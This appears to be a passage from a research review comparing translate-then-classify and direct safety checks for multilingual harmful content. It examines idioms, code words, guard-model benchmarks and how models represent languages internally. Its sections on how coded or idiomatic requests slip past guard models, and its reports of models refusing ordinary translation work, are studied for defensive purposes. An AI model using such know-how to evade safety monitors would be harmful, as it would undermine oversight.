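A translator that recognises the idiom still has to find the right tone. *Ton* is the familiar form of "your", which is normal between friends but can be contemptuous from a stranger, and English has no equivalent. *Casser sa pipe* is a flippant way to say "die". "Kick the bucket" keeps the flippancy, but "Your brother will pass away this evening" loses it and sounds like a nurse gently preparing the family.

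In *A Parallel Cross-Lingual Benchmark for Multimodal Idiomaticity Understanding*, Torunoğlu-Selamet, Arslan and colleagues (2026) asked 89 language experts to find counterparts in 34 languages for English idioms. Some idioms had none. Turkish speakers, for instance, have no idiom for "bear market" and call it a declining market. The counterparts they did find rarely matched the English exactly in scope, tone or emotional colour. A translator can therefore choose the best available idiom and still make a threat milder or harsher.

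Literal translation can even reverse the apparent answer when a speaker is being polite. *Designing LLMs for cultural sensitivity* (Tenzer, Abidi and Feuerriegel, 2025) describes a Japanese employee who is asked whether a report will be ready by five and replies *kanō desu*, "It is possible". The reply can signal hesitation, but the literal English sounds like a yes. The example is an illustration, not a result, since the paper's experiment translated American work e-mails into Japanese. It shows how an accurate translation of the words can misrepresent what the speaker means. Translation could hide an indirect threat in the same way if the threat depends on a set phrase that English readers take as mere courtesy.

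Translation can remove the offence from an insult entirely. *No Language Left Behind* (2022), a large translation project, concentrated on the opposite error, "added toxicity", in which the translation contains toxic words that the original lacked. It compiled lists of toxic words in 200 languages. *Omnilingual MT* (2026) calls the loss "deleted toxicity" but also concentrates on added toxicity, partly because people who use translations object to it more.

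That priority makes sense for a translation product, as the case of the Palestinian worker whose morning greeting became a threat shows. But for a safety check, deleted toxicity is the error that lets harm through, and developers of translation systems have less reason to measure it. They wouldn't find much of it with word lists anyway, because no list of toxic words includes "pipe". The Singlish researchers designed a method, with people checking the machine's output, specifically to preserve harmful expressions rooted in local culture. They still name implicit toxicity that may be lost in translation as one of their main difficulties.

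Some language models refuse to translate offensive text. *On the Implications of Verbose LLM Outputs* (2024) reports that Claude 3.5 declined to translate a phrase into Russian because it contained profanity. In *MultiSlav* (2025), two older models also left some translations blank, GPT-3.5 in 0.55% of cases and PaLM-2 in 0.12%. The researchers checked every blank and found that the sentences covered subjects such as drugs, explosives or racial stereotypes. The refusals were inconsistent. One model translated "When the official arrived, the apartment exploded" into Polish, but its filter blocked the same sentence in Czech.

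Those percentages are a poor guide to moderation, where much more of the text is offensive than in ordinary test sentences. *Translate, then Detect* (2025), a study by researchers at Meta and two universities, found that refusals were a real obstacle when it used Llama 3.1 8B, a small general model from 2024, to translate toxic posts. Further training on translation examples reduced refusals in every language. People checked a sample of posts that the original model seemed to have refused and found that the retrained model had translated all of them. Retraining improved detection in 11 of 17 languages, mostly those with plenty of training text, but sometimes made it worse in the others.

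The effect of a refusal on a safety check depends on the surrounding software. If the software passes "I'm sorry, I can't translate that" to the English classifier, the classifier will label that polite sentence harmless. A careful designer would treat a refusal as a warning, though this would also flag the news report about the apartment. The designer would also need a reliable way to recognise refusals. In the Meta study, an automatic detector flagged some translations of Levantine Arabic posts as refusals, but when people checked a sample, only 40% were.

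A safety-trained translator could therefore fail on the French message by missing the idiom and translating it literally as a phrase about a pipe, or by recognising the idiom as a threat and declining to translate the message at all.

### Speaker, conversation and verdict

Now suppose the translation is perfect: "Your brother is going to kick the bucket this evening." As with the remark about the shop, the classifier can't determine from the sentence alone whether it is a threat. The sender could be a tactless relative at the hospital or a man the brother owes money to.

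A direct check that receives only one message also lacks the rest of the conversation, so translation is not strictly to blame. But translating before checking encourages single-message checks, because translating a whole conversation costs more and takes longer than translating the latest message. Without the earlier messages, the translation itself can also be wrong. If an earlier message concerned a collection of antique pipes, the literal reading would be the right one. *On the Implications of Verbose LLM Outputs* includes a model's reply that there was too little context to translate a phrase accurately. This reply is sensible, but an automatic system usually has nobody to supply the missing context.

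The classifier then returns a label or a score for the English sentence. The translator may have nearly chosen "die" instead of "break his pipe", but if it passes on only one version, the classifier gets no sign that the choice was close. It can label the sentence about a pipe as safe with high confidence, and that label is correct for the English sentence.

### A translation cannot add evidence of harm

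Information theory has a general statement of this loss. Let H stand for whether a message is harmful, S for the source text and T for its translation. The mutual information I(H;S) measures how much knowing S reduces one's uncertainty about H on average. The data-processing inequality then says:

I(H;T) ≤ I(H;S)

In words, a translation made from the source alone can't contain more information about the harm than the source does. The proof is short. The total information that S and T together carry about H can be split in two ways:

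I(H;S,T) = I(H;S) + I(H;T|S) = I(H;T) + I(H;S|T)

The vertical bar means "given". Because the translator works only from S, the translation adds nothing about H for someone who already has S, so I(H;T|S) is zero and I(H;S) = I(H;T) + I(H;S|T). The last term is exactly the amount of information about H that the translation loses. It can't be negative, which gives the inequality.

The French idiom *Il a cassé sa pipe* means that he died. *Il a brisé sa pipe*, which uses a different verb for "break", means only that he broke his pipe. A literal translator writes "He broke his pipe" for both, so no classifier that reads only the English can tell them apart.

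The inequality sets a limit but doesn't give the size of the loss. A translator that writes "He died" for the idiom loses almost nothing relevant to harm. The limit assumes that the translator has no other evidence about the particular message. If the translator can use the previous messages or the sender's history, those belong in S, and a fair comparison would give them to the direct check too.

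### Why a weak classifier may still do better with the translation

I(H;S) measures what an ideal reader could extract from the source. A real classifier may extract very little from it and do better with a translation, even one that loses information. Similarly, someone who reads only English is more likely to identify the murderer in a Finnish detective novel from a mediocre translation than from the original, even though the original contains all the evidence.

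The theory's measure for this is usable information, or V-information, which is how much a text improves the best predictions available from V, the set of classifiers that one could actually use. Translating a text can increase its usable information. If every classifier in V handles only English, a French original provides almost no usable information, while its translation may provide a great deal. This doesn't contradict the inequality, because the translator adds no new evidence about the message. Its knowledge of French lets the classifier use evidence that was already there.

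The results in *Translate, then Detect* fit this account. Translating first beat the best ready-made classifier for the original language in 13 of 16 languages. Against classifiers trained on the same kind of posts as the test, it won in only three of seven. Translation seems to help most when the original-language classifier is weak, as one would expect if the translator supplies knowledge that the classifier lacks.

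Ye and colleagues tested the value of such knowledge more directly. They asked Qwen3-8B, a small model, to produce an equivalent idiom in another language, either from the idiom alone or with a short English explanation of its meaning. Annotators judged 189 valid answers in each condition:

| Answer | Idiom alone | With explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Correct idiom | 53 | 123 |
| Right meaning, but not an idiom | 40 | 30 |
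| Literal, meaning lost | 60 | 6 |
| Wrong in another way | 36 | 30 |

An answer that gives the right meaning in plain words is good enough for a safety check. By that standard, the explanation raised the number of usable answers from 93 (49%) to 153 (81%), and the literal errors nearly disappeared. The idiom was the same in both conditions, but the explanation supplied knowledge that the small model had lacked.

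A pipeline therefore needs a translator that knows more idioms than the classifier, since it can reveal harm that the classifier would otherwise miss. A translator that renders idioms word for word helps with plain French messages, but it removes the evidence when the harm is expressed through an idiom.

### A worked example

Average results can hide this pattern. In an invented example, a system receives 1,000 harmful messages, of which 700 are plain and 300 depend on an idiom. The translation conveys the harm in 95% of the plain messages and 40% of the idiomatic ones. The English classifier catches 90% of the messages whose translations convey the harm and 5% of the others, more or less by luck.

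| | Plain | Idiomatic | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful messages | 700 | 300 | 1,000 |
| Harm survives translation | 665 | 120 | 785 |
| Caught, where the harm survives | 598.5 | 108 | 706.5 |
| Caught, where it does not | 1.75 | 9 | 10.75 |
| Total caught | about 600 | 117 | about 717 |
| Share caught | 86% | 39% | 72% |

The system catches 72% of the harmful messages, but a test made only of plain messages would give a rate of 86%. The system misses 61% of the harmful idiomatic messages, which a tester can find out only by including such messages in the test and counting them separately.

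The example also indicates which improvement would help more. An English classifier that caught every message whose harm survived translation would raise the overall share caught only to 80%. With the classifier unchanged, a translator that conveyed the harm in 80% of the idiomatic messages instead of 40% would raise it to 82%. A team that tested its system only on plain messages would have no reason to try improving the translator first, because the translator already conveys the harm in 95% of them.

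The mix of messages may also change. If people switch to idiom because their plain threats keep getting removed, and idiomatic messages grow to 60% of the total, the same system would catch about 58% overall. Its score on the test of plain messages would still be 86%.

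## Why do checks that read the original text also miss it?

A direct check judges a message in its original language, so translation can't remove the idiom first. But the check still has to identify what the audience takes the words to mean. Developers mostly use word lists, classifiers built on sentence embeddings, and guard models. These differ greatly in how much context they can use, but all of them can judge a message by its surface wording instead of its meaning.

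### How each kind reaches a verdict

The simplest check is a word list, which flags a message if it contains any word on the list. This works for a slur that has no other use, but not for ordinary words with a second meaning. Zhu, Gong and colleagues (2021), in *Self-Supervised Euphemism Detection and Identification for Content Moderation*, give the examples of "pot", which can be marijuana or a cooking vessel, and "heater", which can be a gun or a household appliance. A list must either include these words and flag harmless messages about cooking and heating, or omit them and miss messages that use them to mean drugs or guns.

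A classifier built on sentence embeddings first turns the message into a list of numbers, the embedding, which tends to be similar for texts that people use in similar ways. Call it h. Training on labelled examples sets a weight for each number (together, w) and a constant b. The classifier then computes a score between 0 and 1:

p = 1 / (1 + e^−(w·h + b))

The check flags a message if its score, p, reaches a threshold, often 0.5. If a harmful message and a harmless one have nearly the same embedding, they get nearly the same score.

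Older methods gave each word one fixed set of numbers covering all its senses. On drug forums "ice" can mean methamphetamine, but as Zhu and colleagues explain, sentences about frozen water outweigh that sense in the numbers. Newer methods compute the numbers from the surrounding sentence, so they can distinguish ice in a drink from ice in a complaint about the purity of a vendor's product. Zhu and colleagues used this approach to search online posts for words that stand in for drugs, weapons and sex. At best, 40–45% of their method's top 20 candidates were right, a large improvement on earlier methods. The task is difficult partly because many sentences contain few clues to the hidden meaning. One post in their collection praises the quality and price of something that turns out to be heroin, but the same words could describe an ordinary household product.

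A guard model is a language model that receives a safety policy and a message and generates a label. Its probability for the label "unsafe" can serve as a score. It is trained on far more text than a word list contains, so it may have learned what an idiom means, but it can also rely on superficial cues. *Safety Reconstructed* (2026) revealed test prompts to guard models a tenth at a time, and the scores often jumped as soon as a short, unsafe-looking fragment appeared. Several guard models also did much worse when the decisive words came early in a long message padded with harmless text. The paper proposes a rival design that did better on both tests, so its comparison is not independent. Still, a model that relies on alarming fragments is poorly suited to detecting threats expressed through idiom, which may not contain any.

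### What the training data teaches

A check that reads the original text can still depend on translation if its model was trained on translated data. *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* (Sabadin, Harding and Kingston, 2026) reports that a substantial part of the multilingual training data for two recent guard models, PolyGuard (17 languages) and Qwen3Guard (a reported 119), is machine-translated English safety data. Translated examples can teach a model that an explicit threat is harmful in Polish too, but they are unlikely to contain Polish idioms for killing because they were first written in English.

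Careful adaptation by people doesn't entirely solve this. In *TOXIFRENCH*, Delaval, Yang and colleagues (2025) criticise the French part of a well-known test set whose makers adapted English originals instead of translating them word for word. Two of its comments express American grievances in grammatical French. One asks the baseball player Jose Canseco for a ball, though hardly anyone in France follows baseball. The other tells Barack Obama to stop blocking access to monuments, using the polite verb form *arrêtez* where French internet users would write *arrête*.

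The labels are also a problem, because if most of the examples that annotators mark as hateful contain slurs, a classifier can score well by learning the slurs. Sabadin and colleagues describe four systems, two of them commercial, that in 2021 correctly classified between roughly 18% and 40% of harmless sentences in which people used a slur for their own group with pride or affection. The same systems were almost perfect on harmless swearing, presumably because their training data contained plenty of it. They had learned which words are usually harmless, which is useful but isn't the same as learning what a speaker means by them.

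Annotators can also judge a text by its surface features. In a 2019 study that Sabadin and colleagues cite, annotators who knew that a tweet was probably in African American English were significantly less likely to call it offensive than annotators who saw the same words without that information.

A check usually doesn't know who sent a message or why. Sabadin and colleagues imagine a 13-year-old receiving the message "don't tell your mum about our chats". It could be a step in grooming if it comes from an unknown adult, but it is harmless if it comes from an older sibling planning a surprise present. A check that gets only the words must treat both alike. Sabadin and colleagues know of no public test set in any language with such pairs for grooming, coercion or scams. Delaval and colleagues acknowledge that harm depends on context, but they labelled the comments in their large French collection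 in isolation because moderators often see comments that way.

### Five systems against native speakers

In October 2026 Sabadin and colleagues tested how well five openly available systems separate hateful messages from harmless ones that resemble hate. They used HateCheck, a public English test suite, and its multilingual successor, which covers Arabic, Dutch, French, German, Hindi, Italian, Mandarin, Polish, Portuguese and Spanish. Native-speaking experts wrote or validated the cases.

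The "implicit" hateful cases, 138 to 145 per language, contain no slurs, swearing or explicit insults. The harmless cases, 882 to 973 per language, share words with hate speech because, for example, somebody quotes a hateful remark to condemn it, denies it, or mentions a minority. A system that judges text by its words will tend to flag the harmless cases and pass the hateful ones.

The five systems were:

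- a filter using HurtLex, a list of offensive words in over fifty languages that its makers built partly by translating an Italian source;
- a toxicity classifier built on XLM-RoBERTa, an encoder for many languages;
- Qwen3Guard in a small version with 0.6 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training);
- Qwen3Guard in a larger version with 8 billion;
- PolyGuard, with 7 billion, whose training languages include all eleven in the test.

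A threshold can make any system look strict or lenient, so the researchers mainly compared rankings. Their measure, the AUC (area under the curve), is the probability that a randomly chosen hateful case H gets a higher score than a randomly chosen harmless case B, with ties counting half:

AUC = P(score of H > score of B) + ½ P(score of H = score of B)

A perfect ranking has an AUC of 1, and random guessing gives 0.5. The human standard comes from the native speakers who labelled the same cases when the suites were new. Because they gave only yes-or-no answers, their AUC equals their balanced accuracy, the average of the share of hateful cases caught and the share of harmless cases passed. For example, the English word list caught 39.3% of the implicit hate and passed 47.3% of the harmless cases, so its balanced accuracy was 0.43, slightly worse than guessing.

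These are the scores for five of the eleven languages:

| Language | Native annotators | PolyGuard | Qwen3Guard 8B | Qwen3Guard 0.6B | Classifier | Word list |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 0.99 | 0.87 | 0.84 | 0.73 | 0.52 | 0.43 |
| French | 0.70 | 0.79 | 0.80 | 0.68 | 0.53 | 0.53 |
| Polish | 0.95 | 0.79 | 0.77 | 0.59 | 0.59 | 0.51 |
| Arabic | 0.86 | 0.59 | 0.59 | 0.55 | 0.56 | 0.48 |
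| Hindi (Latin letters) | 0.92 | 0.54 | 0.54 | 0.54 | 0.64 | 0.50 |

Systems fell reliably short of the native speakers in 51 of the 55 combinations of system and language, by between 6 and 55 points. Three of the four exceptions are the guard models in French, where the human standard was low because the annotators had called 55% of the supposedly harmless cases hateful. The fourth is PolyGuard in Dutch. The English standard is unusually high because the English suite kept only cases on which most annotators agreed with the official label, but without English the systems still fell short in 46 of 50 combinations.

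Larger guard models did better, though not in every language. In nine languages the average score rose from 0.65 for the small Qwen3Guard to 0.81 for each of the two larger models. In Arabic and Hindi the score barely changed, although PolyGuard was trained on both. Native speakers had no comparable difficulty with the Arabic cases.

The rankings don't reveal which mistakes each model makes at its normal setting. For the two larger models, these were the error rates:

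| Language | Qwen3Guard 8B: harmless flagged | Qwen3Guard 8B: implicit hate missed | PolyGuard: harmless flagged | PolyGuard: implicit hate missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 26.2% | 8.6% | 60.7% | 0.7% |
| French | 30.3% | 12.1% | 63.0% | 5.0% |
| Polish | 31.1% | 18.6% | 63.9% | 2.9% |
| Arabic | 28.7% | 63.4% | 69.0% | 15.9% |
| Hindi (Latin letters) | 19.9% | 77.1% | 56.7% | 40.0% |

The guard models' miss rates run from 0.7% to 77.1%. PolyGuard missed only 0.7% in English, but it also flagged 60.7% of the harmless English cases. At that setting its balanced accuracy is about 0.69, well below its ranking score of 0.87, so a better threshold would help. In Arabic no threshold would help much, because the ranking is close to chance. The larger Qwen3Guard missed more implicit hate in Arabic than the smaller one (63.4% against 49.7%), while flagging fewer harmless cases.

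The simpler systems' failures are easier to explain. The suite writes Hindi in Latin letters, as many people do online, but the word list, HurtLex, has its Hindi entries in Devanagari script. It therefore flagged nothing in Hindi, so it raised no false alarms but missed every hateful case. Much of the English hate that it did catch contained words such as "gay" and "black", and the same words caused many of its false alarms. The classifier's typical score for a harmless case was 0.03 in French and 0.83 in Portuguese, so using one threshold made it lenient in French and strict in Portuguese.

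There are good reasons not to apply these percentages to AI assistants. The test had the guard models moderate hate speech, but their developers built them to judge requests to a language model under a broad safety policy. PolyGuard received each case as a request with no answer attached. Hate speech also stands in here for harmful instructions, but a person who insults a minority isn't asking for help. And implicit hate doesn't always involve an idiom or a code word. Some of it is hostile in its literal meaning but uses polite words, which should make it easier to catch than a hidden threat.

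The test sentences come from templates, only about 20 per language for implicit hate, and the harmless cases aren't matched one by one with the hateful ones. HateCheck has been public since 2021, so the learned systems may have trained on it, which would inflate their scores. All three researchers are connected with Tuteliq, a company that sells detection of harmful behaviour, and they argue that checks should look for behaviour rather than vocabulary. But they tested no Tuteliq product, and they released their code and the output for every case. They say they haven't tested whether a check based on behaviour would do better. Their evidence that existing checks rely on surface form is much stronger than their case for the alternative.

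### Code words

Studies of code words address hidden meaning more directly, because the literal sentence does not look suspicious. But they test general language models more often than guard models.

*"Newspaper Eat" Means "Not Tasty"* (Wan, Li and Huang, 2026) collects Chinese restaurant and business reviews from Google Maps in which customers hide a complaint. Said quickly, *bù hǎo chī* ("not tasty") sounds like *bào chī*, literally "newspaper eat". A reviewer who writes "Newspaper eat" in English can therefore warn other Chinese speakers without the owner noticing.

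The researchers gave five models a definition and examples of coded language, then asked them whether each review contained such language. A safety check would rarely include such a clear hint.

| Model | Share of coded reviews found | Share of its flags that were right |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini-2.5-Flash | 92% | 67% |
| GPT-5-mini | 80% | 69% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 79% | 77% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 68% | 35% |
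| Qwen2.5-7B | 43% | 80% |

Coded reviews made up about 12% of this collection, but when the researchers labelled 5,391 restaurant reviews by hand, they found only 19 coded ones (0.35%). If Gemini's figures cover the whole collection, it wrongly flagged about 6% of the ordinary reviews. At the same rates, if only 0.35% of reviews were coded, about 19 of every 20 flags would be false. The real share of false flags might be lower, because the collection includes extra reviews that the search picked out as suspicious.

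Some of these reviews use altered spelling or random-looking characters, which are closer to ciphers than to hidden meaning. DeepSeek also had to identify which kind of code a review used, and it did best on the cipher-like ones, where the odd characters are at least a sign that something needs decoding. It found 66% of those, and 84% of its answers were correct. For expressions that also make ordinary sense in Chinese, such as the words for "fried chicken" in place of "super", it found 46%, and 48% of its answers were correct.

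A French example uses only ordinary characters. In some French online groups, *Suédois* ("Swedes") is a sarcastic name for people of North African or Middle Eastern descent. Delaval and colleagues asked GPT-4o-mini to explain a comment that something was no more expensive than teachers and Swedes. The model described it as a price comparison and suggested that the writer might be referring to the cost of living in Sweden.

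The mistake can affect more than one comment because GPT-4o-mini also helped to label the collection. If the model classified a comment as harmless, or gave it a low toxicity score, the researchers kept the label "non-toxic". About 90% of the 53,622 comments got their labels this way. In a sample of 500, human annotators agreed with the rule in essentially every case, so errors must be rare, unless the annotators didn't know the code words either. But a comment with a code word that the model interprets literally can still enter the training data as an example of harmless French, and a classifier trained on that data would learn the same mistake.

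Extremist forums use so many code words and invented terms that outsiders may not be able to follow a conversation. In *IYKYK*, de Kock, Talat and colleagues (2025) studied the white supremacist forum Stormfront and the misogynistic forum Incels. They asked Llama 3.3, a large open model, to put one Incels post into plain English. The post used "roping", which means suicide on that forum, and "going ER", which means committing a mass murder of women. Llama translated "roping" as forming romantic relationships and "going ER" as feeling extreme distress or rage. The post was already in English, so translation between languages can't explain the errors.

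The researchers then tested whether Llama could define such terms, and sociologists who study these groups judged the answers. Given only a term and an explanation of what in-group language is, Llama defined 44.7% of the Incels terms correctly. With fuller instructions and ten posts that used the term, it got 90.3% right. On Stormfront, where users rely more on acronyms and symbols, it reached 73.5% with ten posts. The examples didn't help with "apache", a term from a meme that mocks transgender people, because all ten posts happened to be about helicopters.

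A check on a single message is closer to the 44.7% condition than to the 90.3% one. Safety work may cause part of the difficulty. Developers commonly remove toxic text from training data so that models won't reproduce it. De Kock and colleagues suspect that this also makes models worse at understanding extremist language, though they didn't measure this effect directly. In a few cases, Llama refused to define a term on the grounds that it was hateful.

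A word's appearance can mislead even a model that knows the relevant slurs. In *Decoding Islamophobic Discourse* (Ul Mustafa, Dupart and colleagues, 2025), GPT-4 scored posts from extremist platforms from 0 to 1 for hate towards Muslims. Posts with invented slurs, mostly insulting distortions of "Muslim" or "Islam", scored 0.88 on average. A post about somebody's "Mohammedan friends" scored 0.1, and GPT-4 commented that the word was outdated but the tone was neutral or even slightly positive. That post is hard to judge without knowing where it appeared. When "Mohammedan" came with "wretches", the score was 0.9. GPT-4 also mistook "abdul", which the forums use as a contemptuous name for any Muslim man, for the name of the person addressed. It still gave that post the maximum score, but cited a cruder slur in the same sentence as the reason.

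### The main model has to understand too

When a check misses a code word, the AI assistant gives harmful help only if its main model, which writes the answer, interprets the word as intended and responds to that meaning. If the main model also takes the words literally, someone who meant people of North African descent gets information about Sweden.

For hidden harmful requests, this can be written as a product:

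share answered harmfully = u × (1 − r) × m

u is the share of requests whose intended meaning the main model understands, r is the share of those that it refuses, and m is the share of the remaining requests that the check misses. The formula assumes that the main model can help with any request it understands and doesn't refuse.

Some evidence suggests that the gap in understanding is real. In the study of Chinese reviews, Gemini found 92% of the coded reviews and Qwen2.5-7B found 43%, so between 49% and 57% of the coded reviews were found by Gemini but missed by Qwen. The comparison isn't exact, because Qwen2.5-7B is a general model about as large as a typical guard model, not a guard model itself. It was also more cautious about flagging, and noticing a code is easier than understanding it.

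Delaval and colleagues found that Llama Guard, a model built for safety checks, caught 37.9% of toxic French comments, while GPT-4o caught 99.3%. GPT-4o also flagged about 30% of the harmless comments, compared with 3% for Llama Guard, so part of the gap is due to GPT-4o being stricter.

Guard models are usually small because running them adds cost and delay to every message. If main models improve faster than guard models, the gap between them may grow. In a hypothetical example, an assistant receives 100 requests with hidden harmful meaning, and its guard model misses 80% of those the main model would answer.

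| | Older main model | Newer, refuses as often | Newer, refuses more often |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requests it grasps | 40 | 90 | 90 |
| Share of those it refuses | 50% | 50% | 90% |
| Requests it would answer | 20 | 45 | 9 |
| Harmful answers that get past the guard model | 16 | 36 | about 7 |

The newer model makes the system more dangerous if it understands more but refuses at the old rate, and safer if it refuses more than about 78% of the requests it understands. Whether a better main model raises or lowers the risk depends on whether its safety training applies to what it now understands. There is some reason to expect that it will, since a model can't deliberately refuse a request whose harmful meaning it has missed, but understanding a request doesn't guarantee a refusal.

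The example also treats the guard model's miss rate as independent of the main model's refusals. *Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses* (2026) reports that main models and guard models both respond more to wording than to intent, so the guard model may help least with the requests that the main model fails to refuse. In that case, m would be higher than a test on all harmful requests suggests. None of these studies measured u, r and m on the same set of requests.

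A check may detect harmful meaning more easily in the answer than in the request. If the main model interprets a veiled question correctly and replies in plain words, the harm is explicit in the answer. This advantage disappears if the answer keeps the code word.

The condition also has exceptions. Someone can ask an assistant to proofread or translate a slogan whose hidden meaning neither the model nor the check recognises, and the human audience will still understand the result. On a social network, any post the check misses can do harm even if no AI model understands it, because human readers do. Readers in Rwanda, for example, already knew who "cockroaches" referred to.

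### Do multilingual models translate internally?

A check that reads the original text may still do something like translating it into English, which could explain why even models trained on Arabic get weak results in it. A language model processes text in layers, each of which computes a new set of numbers, called a representation, from the one before. *LinguaMap* (2026) summarises several studies which found that models such as LLaMA-2 use English-like representations in their middle layers, even when the question and answer are both in another language. An idiom with no close English equivalent could lose some of its meaning in those layers.

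The comparison with translation is imperfect because a representation that resembles English can still carry distinctions that English words lack, whereas the English sentence "He broke his pipe" retains nothing of the French idiom. Researchers also disagree about how closely the middle layers resemble English. *Tracing Multilingual Representations in LLMs with Cross-Layer Transcoders* (2025) examined a small Llama model and found language-specific features in the early and late layers, with language-neutral ones between them. The pattern held when the model completed "The best dish is" in different languages with suitable local food. According to *I play of the cello* (2026), earlier research suggests that shared representations aren't completely neutral and may lean towards English or other languages that dominate the training data. *Choosing the Right Language Mode at Inference Time for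 Multilingual Reliability* (2026) describes a mixture of shared and language-specific activity that varies from layer to layer.

The idea that models process every language through English fits questions about culture even less well. *Language over Content* (2025) traced the internal paths that a model used to answer such questions. The paths overlapped heavily for questions about different cultures in the same language, but far less for questions about the same culture in different languages. The model apparently doesn't convert every question into a common English form before looking for the answer.

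The language of a question can affect whether a model retrieves what it knows. *Cultural Awareness is Represented but Not Decoded* (2026) tested 18 open models on mythology. Among the models that the researchers could compare in both languages, average accuracy was 0.23 in English and 0.19 in the language of the culture concerned. The results varied by culture. English was better by 0.24 for Greek myths and 0.18 for Egyptian ones, while the native language was better by 0.07 for Chinese myths and 0.06 for Finnish ones. The paper's explanation is that most modern writing on Greek and Egyptian myth is in English, whereas Chinese and Finnish speakers document their own traditions. If historical references in threats behave similarly, a check might recognise a massacre that English-language journalists covered heavily but miss one described mainly in local writing, or recognise it only when the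 message is in the local language.

Models seem to preserve general meaning better than cultural detail. *Same Lesson, Different Story* (2026) had models write stories from proverbs in different languages. The models kept each proverb's lesson but changed who was in the story, who acted and who had power over whom. Those changes may not matter for a proverb about patience, but they would alter most of the meaning of a veiled threat, which depends on who will do what to whom.

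Developers can't simply make all languages as alike as possible inside the model. *Rethinking Cross-lingual Alignment* (2025) notes that developers try to bring other languages closer to well-resourced ones, whose representations hold much of the model's knowledge, but warns that this can erase cultural differences. *Multilingual Vision-Language Models, A Survey* (2025) gives the example that Western readers associate dogs with loyalty, but calling someone a dog in Chinese or Arabic can be an insult. A model that treats Arabic like a Western language may become better at recognising an explicit Arabic threat but worse at recognising this insult.

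These experiments used food, myths and proverbs, not threats, and most examined open models rather than guard models. If models process other languages internally in English, that could help explain why direct checks miss idioms, but the Arabic results have simpler possible causes, such as too little Arabic training data or poor translations in it.

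## Is it safer to judge the original text or its translation?

The answer depends mostly on how good a classifier the developer has for the original language. Translating into English first lets the developer use one strong classifier for many languages, but it may remove idiom, register and wordplay. Researchers have compared the two approaches mainly on hate speech and insults. None of the comparisons below counts messages with hidden meaning separately, so they give only indirect evidence about idioms and code words.

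### The case for translating

Developers have far more labelled examples of harmful text in English than in most other languages, and for some languages they have none. By translating text into English, they can train, test and update a single classifier.

*Translate, then Detect* tested the options of a developer who has to choose from ready-made parts, running 27 combinations of translators and classifiers on 17 languages. Translation won in 13 of 16 languages when the researchers compared the best translated combination with the best direct classifier that had not trained on similar posts. This comparison somewhat favours translation, because there were more translated combinations to choose from. But translation still won in 12 of the 16 when the researchers used one fixed classifier.

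With fixed classifiers, the benefit of translation grew with the amount of web text in the language and with the quality of the translation. The researchers warn that translating could therefore widen the gap between well-served and badly served languages. But when they used the small Llama 3.1 8B as the judge, it did better on translations than on originals in six of the seven languages with the least text, presumably because it could barely read those languages.

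An older study, *Better to Ask in English* (Dey, Tarannum and colleagues, 2024), favours English less strongly than it often seems to. It tested whether three models could tell if one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither. GPT-4 was right on 87% of the English pairs but only 65% to 72% of the Bangla, Hindi and Urdu ones. This shows why a developer would like to work in English. But the English pairs were the originals and the others were translations of them, so the experiment doesn't test what happens when a system translates a Hindi message into English first. And when the task was to label a sentence's topic, Gemini Pro did slightly worse in English under most of the instructions tested.

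### The case for reading the original

A direct check is strongest where developers have labelled examples written in the language itself. In *When Does Hate Transfer?*, Bokaei, Magdy and Webber (2026) trained a separate copy of Llama-3-8B on hate speech in each of 14 languages, with about 2,000 to 9,000 examples per language. Tested in its own language, each copy beat general models without this training, including GPT-4o. The copies' F1 scores, which balance the share of hateful posts caught against the share of flags that are right, ranged from 75 out of 100 in Korean and Chinese to 96 in English.

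Training in another language was usually a poor substitute for training in the language of the test. On French posts, the copy trained on English scored 78 and the copy trained on French scored 94. Persian was an exception. It had the smallest training set, and the Arabic and Indonesian copies did better on it than the Persian copy. Bokaei and colleagues didn't test translation, and each copy had the advantage of training on posts from the same collection as its test. Still, their results fit those of *Translate, then Detect*, where translation did much less well against classifiers with that advantage.

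In *Is Hate Lost in Translation?*, Chan, Nguyen and Joshi (2024) asked GPT-3.5, now a very old model, whether posts in Italian, Chinese and a mix of English and Tamil were hateful towards LGBTQIA+ people. The model then translated the same posts into English and judged them again. The miss rates below come from the published results, and the false alarm rates are calculated from those results and the number of hateful posts in each collection.

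| Language | Missed: original | Missed: translation | False alarms: original | False alarms: translation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Italian | 11% | 32% | 73% | 57% |
| Chinese | 26% | 34% | 15% | 17% |
| English-Tamil | 50% | 71% | 15% | 7% |

The model missed more hate after translation in all three languages. In Italian and English-Tamil, though, it also raised fewer false alarms, so part of the change is that it flagged fewer posts of any kind. The low miss rate for the Italian originals is not much of an achievement when the model also flagged nearly three-quarters of the harmless posts. Chinese is the clearest loss, since both error rates rose. (The paper reports an even larger loss in Chinese on a measure of agreement, but that score is identical to the Tamil one and doesn't fit the other Chinese results, so it is probably a copying error.)

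When the researchers trained the model on each type of text, the version trained on originals did better in all three languages. It caught more of the hateful posts, and a larger share of its flags were correct. This is stronger evidence than the table for judging the original text directly, because a change in strictness alone can't explain both improvements.

Some of the mistakes hid harm. In Tamil slang, the number nine can refer to a transgender person, and the model turned a taunt containing it into a compliment, "you are a 9 out of 10". A threat to hit someone with a slipper became a wish to talk to somebody called Serpala. A northern Italian slang term for mocking gay men became "the big bus". Literal translation also caused a false alarm by making an Italian oath about the Madonna, which people shout in anger at nobody in particular, look like sexual abuse in English.

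Translation can also keep the meaning of an insult but make it too mild. Usman, Ahmad and colleagues (2025), in *Multilingual Hate Speech Detection in Social Media Using Translation-Based Approaches*, used Google Translate on tweets in English, Spanish and Urdu. It changed *hijo de puta* ("son of a bitch") to "jerk", and *¡Qué mierda de gente!* (roughly "What shitty people!") to "What bad people!". The researchers attribute about 20% of the 126 errors they counted in Spanish to ambiguous translation. The examples are more useful than this percentage, because the error count is inconsistent with others in the paper and the researchers didn't judge the same tweets with and without translation. In their survey *Multilingual Hate Speech Detection and Counterspeech Generation*, Safdari Fesaghandis and Maity (2026) similarly conclude that translating into English can be a good strategy but may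 lose social and cultural context.

### Five models on the same Urdu posts

In *Unseen Harm*, Kara-Isitt, Khosla and Swift (2026) compared the two designs on newer models, using about 4,500 posts from five Urdu collections. Each model first labelled the original post as hate, offensive (rude, but not hateful towards a group) or normal. It then translated the post into English and labelled its own translation. For the translation, it was told to preserve the tone and not soften anything.

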